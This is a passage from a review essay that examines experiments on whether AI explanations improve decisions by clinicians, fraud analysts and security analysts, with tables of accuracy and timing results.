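The doctors' ratings of each explanation didn't correlate with how often they looked at it, which suggests the same problem with gaze as a measure, or perhaps a problem with the ratings. They generally found the explanations useful, rating them 3.2 out of 4 on average. The past cases received the lowest rating, 1.4, yet attracted the most gaze for their size on the screen. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone miss important parts of how doctors use explanations, which is consistent with the preferences for ingredient lists and written text in the earlier experiments.

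Every doctor saw the same four types of explanation and nobody worked without them, so the simulation can't show whether explanations prevented unsafe prescriptions or whether better ones would have prevented more. It shows that experienced people can reject most dangerous advice without any sign of relying on the explanation. Where that is true, improving an explanation score can do little to improve safety.

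### Clinicians who don't mind conflicting explanations

Interviews with intensive-care staff in Australia suggest a similar attitude to explanation quality. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They saw alerts for two patients, each with the top three factors from two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods included the correct vital sign but ranked it differently.

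The clinicians didn't regard these conflicts between methods as a major concern, provided the alerts were accurate, although such conflicts get a lot of attention in research on explanation metrics. They valued explanations, especially for complicated or unfamiliar patients, but expected to need them less as they gained experience with the tool.

That condition greatly limits the finding, because Rahman chose only alerts that had proved accurate. On a ward, nobody knows whether an alert is accurate when it appears, and a plausible but wrong factor might persuade a nurse to believe a false alarm or look for the wrong problem. The clinicians' attitude makes more sense for an alert that sends someone to examine the patient, since the examination can correct a bad explanation. It would be riskier for a recommended dose, where a doctor may act on the explanation without further checks.

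## Diagnostic error in experiments with clinicians

In most clinical experiments on explanations, doctors diagnose cases whose answers the researchers already know, and the researchers count the mistakes. The most useful designs have three conditions: doctors working alone, doctors with the AI's advice, and doctors with the advice plus an explanation. The advice-only condition matters because good advice usually reduces errors by itself, and without that condition researchers can mistake the effect of the advice for an effect of the explanation.

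### What the explanation adds to the advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Some of the AI advice they saw came from a standard model, and some came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians saw the advice alone, and the others also saw heatmaps.

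Two smaller experiments used all three conditions. In one, published in 2025, ten sonographers estimated how many days old a pregnancy was from ultrasound images. In the other, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes this second experiment.

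| Experiment | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model (accuracy) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models (accuracy) | 73.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Age of pregnancy (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Brain tumour grade (accuracy) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Where performance improved, most of the improvement came from the AI's advice. The sonographers' average error fell by 7.8 days when they saw the AI's estimate and by another 1.4 days when they saw the explanation. The neurosurgeons gained 5.2 percentage points from the AI's prediction and 0.8 from the heatmap. The gain from the heatmap, about 7 of their 875 readings, wasn't statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed in response to the heatmaps, 31% got worse.

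In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). The intervals overlap so much that the extra 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Some of the ten sonographers did worse with explanations than with the AI's estimate alone. The average change was small, so a few would probably have done worse by chance even if explanations had the same effect on everyone. Explanations may still suit some people and confuse others, which would be important for a hospital to know.

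The clearest positive result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which compared an AI that explained its diagnoses with a standard AI that didn't. Explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared, by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations increased trust and confidence but didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with unexplained AI advice.

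More explanation can also reduce clinicians' accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) in which 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed AI output. The simplest version gave only the AI's advice. Later versions added a confidence score, a map of where the tumour was, and then a more detailed map together with the confidence score. Clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one and found them harder to understand, but their trust did not change significantly. The experiment varied how much information the clinicians received, so it doesn't show that more accurate maps would have the same effect.

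### When the advice is wrong

A faithful heatmap might reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, like the scanner mark in the earlier example. Jabbour and colleagues came close to testing this with their biased models. The heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, which gave attentive clinicians a reason to distrust the advice.

The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out either slight harm or a useful warning that recovers almost two thirds of the loss. Even with the heatmaps, clinicians were about 9 points less accurate than with no AI, so a hospital could not have relied on the heatmaps to make the biased models safe.

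Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced overreliance on incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result wasn't caused by flaws in a particular attribution method.

The kind of explanation can affect physicians' accuracy more when the AI's advice is right than when it is wrong. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice and one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation marked the area of the X-ray that supported the advice, while a global explanation compared the X-ray with an example from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they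 were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

Local explanations would produce better average results than global ones if the AI was right in more than about a quarter of cases, according to the formula for persuasion and team accuracy. But neither kind protected physicians from wrong advice. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when they had local explanations, which saves time when the advice is right but may be a concern when it is wrong. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

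### Two experiments on written reasoning

Two experiments published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether written reasoning from a language model helps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

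A control group worked without AI. The other radiologists received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard output (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the standard output nor the list was significantly better than no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's mistakes.

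Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) were more worried by their results in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint that reports one experiment with 623 laypeople and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

The laypeople each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images or a written explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to their accuracy.

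| Version | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph of a skin condition. The AI's prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points for the written explanation. The written explanation therefore did 8.1 points worse, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

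In a press account of this result, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true of the averages, but another account, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), adds that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the results differ

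The studies disagree partly because they report different outcomes. Spitzer and colleagues emphasise average accuracy, which was highest with written reasoning. Written reasoning also did best on average among the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues base their warning on separate results for right and wrong advice, which reveal differences that are not visible in the average.

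Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. With the AI right on about 10 photographs in 12, the same formula gives an average gain of 2.9 points. If laypeople responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, a rough estimate is that written explanations would do worse on average than the bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

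Even the gain at 83% accuracy may not be worth having. Most of the improvement from AI assistance in this experiment came from recognising harmless moles, and average accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm.

The experiments also differ in whether the AI's accuracy varied with the type of explanation. Xu and colleagues used the same classifier with every kind of explanation, so the advice was always equally accurate. In the radiology experiment, changing the format also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases when it wrote a chain of thought and 75% with the standard output. When it listed five possible diagnoses, the first was correct in only 65% of cases, although the list included the correct diagnosis in 80%.

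These gaps could account for much of the apparent effect of format. Radiologists accepted correct advice about nine times in ten, so one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points, compared with the chain of thought's 7.2-point advantage over the standard output. Its advantage over the list could come entirely from better advice, because the list's first suggestion was wrong in three more cases out of 20 than the chain of thought's diagnosis.

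Spitzer and colleagues found that the chain of thought still did better in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant effect. They point out that this removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. That's a fair objection, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to separate the effect of the format from the effect of a better diagnosis.

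Their data also give little evidence that an AI's written reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, at least compared with almost no reasoning.

| Format | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Each range covers cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a chain of thought as with the standard output, but much more often with the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest this may be because a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the chains of thought 189.

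GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format could have raised their accuracy just by leading them to accept more of GPT-4's advice.

The models also produced the two kinds of text differently. The radiologists read reasoning that GPT-4 had written while working out its own diagnosis. In the skin experiments, a separate classifier made the diagnosis. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received that diagnosis even when it was wrong, and was instructed to explain the reason for the diagnosis and list only criteria it was certain of.

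A model with those instructions will tend to look for features that support the label. In one example, the classifier had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. The explanation described the mole as asymmetrical and attributed other standard warning signs to it, and a layperson had little chance of recognising the mistake. Such explanations also could not show how the classifier had reached its answer, because GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations.

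Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step argument may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its diagnosis either. But a specialist may spot a mistake in it, such as a misread scan. All of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in the chain-of-thought format came with incorrect explanations.

### Expertise, and how much there was to lose

The difference in expertise is the obvious explanation for the disagreement. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, while the laypeople had only a short tutorial on melanoma. A specialist can check a written argument against the image, which a layperson may be unable to do. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form one.

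Their main evidence is that wrong advice hardly changed the primary care physicians' accuracy. This is weaker than it looks, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. The laypeople were right 69.7% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could fall much further. Some of the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice could therefore come from the difficulty of the task.

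Xu and colleagues partly address this by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Dermatology knowledge was also associated with less deference, defined as getting answers right only when the AI was right. These comparisons support the idea that expertise protects people, but they don't show how often physicians rejected a wrong suggestion because they recognised the error.

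Some physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw the advice first. Seeing the advice first increased the share of physicians who deferred to the AI, and the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. A busy clinic that shows physicians the photograph and the AI's answer together may lose some of the protection that their expertise provides.

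Written explanations did help these physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Written explanations kept their advantage over other kinds of explanation when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues did not test whether better-matched confidence prevents harm, but it could do so even without improving the first diagnosis, because a physician who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can ask a dermatologist or order a biopsy.

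The differences between formats are also quite uncertain among doctors. For radiologists, a chain of thought had an effect of between 0.3 and 14.2 points compared with the standard output. For primary care physicians, written text had an effect of between −20.7 and 4.4 points compared with the prediction alone. A true benefit of two or three points would be compatible with both ranges.

The experiments also used different baselines. The standard output in the radiology experiment averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason. The bare prediction in dermatology gave no reasons but included the classifier's confidence, which may itself be useful. Each primary care physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, and the radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations saw four, so both experiments provide less evidence about the AI's errors than their total numbers of decisions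 suggest.

### What 51 imaging studies add

In the broadest review of this research, Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations for medical images. They kept 51 studies and rejected another 90 papers at the final stage because no healthcare professionals had evaluated the explanations.

Of the 51 studies, 34 explicitly measured clinicians' decisions or diagnostic accuracy. By the review's count, 23 of these had positive results, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found harm. On its face, this record is encouraging, with benefits in about two thirds of the 34 studies.

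But these 23 studies don't all show that explanations helped. The review includes comparisons with either unexplained AI or no AI, and one of its positive examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, almost all of which came from the prediction. Readers can't tell from the total how many of the other 22 studies would still count as positive if they had compared explained AI with the same AI unexplained.

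Many of the studies were also very small. The median number of clinicians was 10, and one study had a single evaluator. Small studies can easily show large improvements by chance, and researchers may be more willing to publish those than disappointing results.

The reviewers rated only 8 studies as having a low risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the method were less likely to have distorted the results. They rated 13 as moderate and 31 as high. These add up to 52, so the reviewers must have miscounted or counted one study twice. The ratings partly reflect sample size, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk. That is a reasonable warning about small samples, but a low-risk rating doesn't mean that a study tested the effect of explanations.

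Several of the 8 studies measured only what clinicians thought or understood. One was a survey of 97 clinicians, and another found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. The review reports how explanations affected clinicians' diagnoses in three of the 8, and none of the three showed a clear improvement. The neurosurgeons improved with heatmaps, but not significantly. The clinicians assessing breast cancer did worse with more detail, and emergency physicians who used an AI with heatmaps at work did not change their diagnoses.

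Across the review, favorable opinions of explanations were much more common than evidence that explanations improved safety. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and 20 of 22 reported that clinicians found explanations useful for their work. Only 6 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and 2 of these had positive results. In one of the 2 with negative results, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

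Ud Din and colleagues think example-based explanations are more promising than heatmaps because examples make clinicians compare alternatives. In one experiment with 16 readers, showing similar cases instead of a heatmap raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians made more accurate decisions when they saw arguments for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. Both results fit the idea that explanations help when they make people think, but the samples were small.

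The review's strongest evidence for this preference comes from an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022), in which 118 people used counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. People with counterfactuals reported more trust and satisfaction and understood the system better. This result is less relevant to doctors because the participants were not medical experts. The review acknowledges this but still includes them in its total of 861 clinicians.

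The review also omits four of the most informative experiments, by Jabbour and colleagues, Prinster and colleagues, Chanda and colleagues, and Kayser and colleagues (on chest X-rays). This may be because the search required words related to surveys or questionnaires, which an experiment on diagnostic accuracy may not use. Adding the four would improve the evidence considerably, but it wouldn't show a consistent benefit. One found a modest gain, one found an uncertain gain, one had no condition without explanations, and one found no overall difference.

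### Explanation quality and error

Nearly all of these experiments test whether explanations help or which kind helps most. None relates an automatic score for faithfulness, localization or stability to clinicians' diagnostic errors, judging by the published papers or Ud Din and colleagues' summaries of them.

Research on prostate cancer comes a little closer to testing whether explanation quality predicts diagnostic error. Ten radiologists gave poor ratings to a range of heatmaps for prostate MRI, mainly because the heatmaps put the lesion in the wrong place. A companion study found that such explanations did not help radiologists detect lesions more accurately. We would expect this result if heatmaps have to locate the lesion correctly to be useful. But the researchers did not compare well-placed and badly placed heatmaps of the same lesion, so the heatmaps might have failed for other reasons.

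Two of the experiments on language models graded explanations and examined how people used them. In Xu and colleagues' study, three dermatologists rated every heatmap, set of similar images and written explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how much it supported diagnosis. An explanation counted as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both scales. The dermatologists agreed only moderately, which would make any relation between quality and error harder to detect.

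For primary care physicians, the differences between formats were similar for high-quality and low-quality explanations. For laypeople, the advantage of written text was most noticeable when the AI was right but the explanation was poor. There, text improved accuracy by 11.7 points more than heatmaps and 9.2 points more than similar images. They apparently found the text persuasive even when dermatologists judged it to be poor.

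Of these experiments, this comes closest to relating an explanation score to error, but it mainly compares formats of similar quality. Zewe states that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, but those comparisons don't show that poor text persuaded people more than good text. DHInsights describes the poor explanations as intentional, but GPT-4V wrote each one in a single attempt and the researchers did not select or edit them. Like Kayser and colleagues, they did not randomly assign good and bad explanations to the same image.

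Spitzer and colleagues classified GPT-4's explanations as correct or incorrect and concluded that an explanation's correctness had little influence on whether radiologists followed the advice. When the chain of thought led to the right diagnosis, radiologists accepted it in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% with an incorrect one. When the standard output gave the right diagnosis, they accepted it in 90.1% of cases with a correct explanation and 81.2% with an incorrect one. These comparisons involve different patients, and 20 cases are too few to separate the effect of an explanation's quality from the difficulty of the case. When the chain of thought led to a wrong diagnosis, its explanation was always wrong too, so the experiment cannot show whether better reasoning would have made those four errors easier to catch or more convincing.

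## Evidence from working systems: incident response times and patient outcomes

In most of the experiments with clinicians, taking a few extra seconds to read an explanation did no harm. Time matters more in a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack and new alerts keep arriving while they read. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which analysts ignore 62%. An explanation here should save more time than it takes to read, without causing analysts to miss more attacks.

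### What the clock measures

Response teams usually measure three intervals in an incident. Time to detect runs from the start of the incident to the first alert. Time to acknowledge runs from the alert until someone starts work on it, and time to resolve runs from the alert until the problem is over. Some organisations measure time to resolve from a different starting point, so figures from two companies may not be comparable.

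An explanation arrives with the alert, so any time it saves would come afterwards. It could help an analyst decide whether the alert is real, or help an engineer find the cause later. It could also help at handover, if the next shift can read why the system raised the alert instead of working it out again. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of what SOC staff think of language models, one expert said that analysts spend a lot of time filling in report templates and summarising alerts. Some teams had tried using language models for this.

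AI tools can also save time without explaining anything. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides alert screening into filtering, triage, correlation and generative augmentation. A filter that removed half the false alarms would save analysts time even if it never explained why it removed them. Faster incident response is therefore weak evidence that explanations helped.

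A shorter response time can also mean less checking. Suppose a team spends 20 minutes on each of 100 alerts. A new tool adds explanations that lead analysts to dismiss half of the alerts after 2 minutes, and the average falls to 11 minutes. If two of the dismissed alerts were real attacks, the log records them as two of the quickest cases. They are also missing from the average time to resolve an attack, because nobody has recognised them as attacks.

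*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) recommends considering analysts' workload together with the share of attacks missed. A system that sent nothing to analysts would reduce their workload to zero but miss every attack. The paper's automated system, AIDA, missed 7 of the 225 attacks in a set of 1,247 alerts.

Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, argue that comparing two groups' speeds is uninformative when one group is systematically more accurate. Their 181 freelancers earned more for being both fast and accurate, so someone who expected to get a question wrong could sensibly skip it to save time. Bono and Xu therefore estimated how long each group would take at the same accuracy, and found that people with Microsoft's Copilot assistant were about 30% faster. The experiment compared people with and without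 the whole assistant, so the result doesn't show what any explanations contributed.

### Two timed experiments with fraud analysts

The experiments that best separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rest of the tool come from fraud review. An online retailer used a model to score each purchase for risk. The system approved low-risk purchases, rejected high-risk ones, and sent uncertain ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues timed three professional analysts as they reviewed past purchases from the uncertain group. The analysts first saw only the purchase details, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

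*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the sample, which was the true rate, rather than half as before. Analysts could now send a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The experiment also included two placebo conditions, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

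They also replaced accuracy as the main outcome with the percentage of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They set the cost of missing a fraud at three times the value of the purchase and the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times its value, so one missed fraud costs as much as 3.75 wrongly blocked purchases of the same size.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
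|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

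In the first experiment, analysts who saw the score worked 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to about chance. Measuring only speed would have made the score look like a success. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the score again made analysts faster, and their accuracy went up. Adding explanations to the score slowed them down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and did not significantly change the revenue lost. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the explanations gave analysts more to read without telling them anything new.

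In the 2022 study, the researchers added 600 seconds for each purchase that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. If the averages in the table include this penalty, as the method implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer referrals. Without the penalty, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone and between 42 and 53 seconds with an explanation, depending on the kind, so explanations still added reading time.

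Accuracy is even more misleading in this experiment than time. Because 85% of the purchases were legitimate, an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy but also lost the most revenue, although the difference in revenue could be due to chance. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds.

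### What random explanations reveal about quality

The placebo conditions are the most relevant to explanation scores, because a list of randomly chosen features should score badly on any reasonable test of faithfulness. If faithfulness made analysts faster or better at catching fraud, analysts given random lists should have done clearly worse than those given LIME or SHAP explanations, but they did about as well on revenue and were no slower.

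The analysts rated the available information much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant, even though they still had the same purchase details and score, but they didn't refer more cases to senior colleagues. With real explanations, they felt surer of their decisions than with the score alone, but their results didn't improve. They were most confident with LIME, feeling certain of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

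This is good evidence against a large effect of explanation quality on this task, but it comes from three analysts who saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. If so, a bad explanation would have done no harm. An experiment that mixed real and random lists from the start might have found a difference. The insulin experiment described earlier found that faulty explanations reduced the benefit to doctors, though its measure combined accuracy with confidence.

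Jesus and colleagues also measured how varied the explanations were, which a computer can calculate without users. Across all the purchases, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter used 107. Analysts were slowest with LIME and fastest with TreeInterpreter, so greater variety went with faster decisions. This pattern didn't hold in the second experiment, which had the same retailer and analysts, because LIME was the fastest of the three. Three methods are also too few to establish a relation between variety and speed.

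### Explained alerts in security work

The largest experiment on security alerts tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money). In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each with a queue of 25 real emails. The control group saw the emails in random order. In the second group's queue, emails the AI had flagged as malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know an AI had sorted them. The third group saw the same order as the second, along with the AI's verdicts, a short reason for each, and figures on the AI's usual accuracy.

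Bono reports that analysts with the AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Analysts with full access to the AI spent about 50 minutes on the queue, compared with 57 for the control group, a difference that wasn't significant. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but its figures are only consistent with total minutes.) The 6.5-fold gain comes from a calculation in which analysts skip every email that the AI rates as harmless. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to knowing the AI's rating.

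The explanation accounts for an unknown share of that 17%, because the verdict, the reason and the accuracy figures always appeared together. The experiment can't support the claim in Bono's abstract that explanations are a significant driver of efficiency, because no group saw verdicts without reasons.

The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created false verdicts. When he labeled a malicious email harmless, he attached a reason taken from a harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the reason for clearing a real Microsoft 365 message. Analysts who saw these verdicts and reasons missed 46% of such attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. When the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious, seeing its verdict made no significant difference.

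Bono argues that this supports letting the AI close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts will mostly agree with it anyway. The argument has some merit, but even the misled analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the AI had missed, and they would catch none of these if the software closed the emails first. If the AI finds 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team catches about 70% of all attacks. If the analysts also check the rest of the queue, the figure rises to about 81%. Checking everything yields far fewer attacks per minute, because the additional attacks take a long time to find. An organisation has to decide whether catching those 11 additional attacks in every 100 is worth the time, and it can't decide that from a measure of speed alone.

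A smaller experiment shows a similar conflict between types of explanation. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify 16 simulated alerts, 4 with each type of explanation. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported times and accuracy.

| Explanation | Seconds per alert | Correct | Correct decisions per minute | Errors per 100 alerts |
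|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 18.4 | 65% | 2.1 | 35 |
| Two or three written sentences | 16.7 | 71% | 2.6 | 29 |
| Counterfactual | 21.2 | 78% | 2.2 | 22 |
| Confidence, with written reasons on request | 19.1 | 82% | 2.6 | 18 |

Participants decided fastest with written reasons alone, but novices sometimes accepted those reasons uncritically. When shown confidence with optional reasons, participants took 2.4 seconds longer per alert and made the same number of correct decisions per minute, but far fewer errors. If each error might be a missed attack, the extra time is worthwhile. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the results as preliminary because the sample was small. Everyone saw an explanation for every alert, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the explanations worked better than a verdict alone.

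*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) did compare alerts with and without explanations, in an older experiment with 159 people who knew the basics of explainable AI. SHAP explanations affected how participants reasoned about the alerts but didn't significantly change their performance. The model's confidence remained a leading source of evidence for participants, which is consistent with its usefulness in the chest X-ray and visual question experiments.

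SOC staff seem keener on explanations than these results justify. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 of them and interviewed 24, and found that participants were willing to accept AI outputs with relevant, evidence-backed explanations even when the AI was less accurate. That may be reasonable if the explanation helps them find the errors, but the phishing experiment shows how it could go wrong. Rastogi and colleagues also warn of "explanation friction", where an explanation is too long or complicated for the situation. For example, a paragraph that helps a specialist reconstruct an attack may only delay someone who has seconds to decide whether to pass the alert on.

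*How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, by Singh and Mulgund, found that explanations moved analysts' attention from the original signal to the explanation. It concludes that explanations redistribute mental work instead of removing it. This could also have happened to the fraud analysts, who read more but did not make better decisions.

### AI assistants in daily use

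In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) compared organisations before and after they adopted Microsoft's generative AI tools. After adoption, the organisations spent less time classifying alerts about possible data leaks and resolving conflicts between device policies. The researchers warn that they can't establish cause, since organisations that adopt such a tool may also be making other changes.

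They also measured how often teams reopened security incidents. This helps to interpret the speed results, because a team that closes incidents carelessly should have to reopen more of them. Adoption was associated with a significantly lower probability of reopening an incident. But this measure misses some mistakes, because a team reopens an incident only if someone notices the error. None of these measures separates the effect of explanations from the effects of the tool's other functions.

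Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, worked inside a SOC for over a year and built an AI companion that its analysts could adapt to their own needs. They report that the more analysts shaped its behaviour, the more comfortable they became with trusting it, and that productivity improved as a result. Adapting the companion could be linked to trust for reasons unrelated to how well it explained itself. The analysts may have removed its faults, in which case more trust was appropriate, or analysts who already found it useful would have had more reason to spend time adapting it.

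### Finding the cause of an outage

When a large online service fails, engineers often spend much of their time working out which component caused the problem. A tool that names the component and shows the evidence could shorten this search considerably. *KRCA* (2026) describes such a tool at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, where finding the root cause had taken about 52 minutes on average. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the tool identified both the right component and the right type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents.

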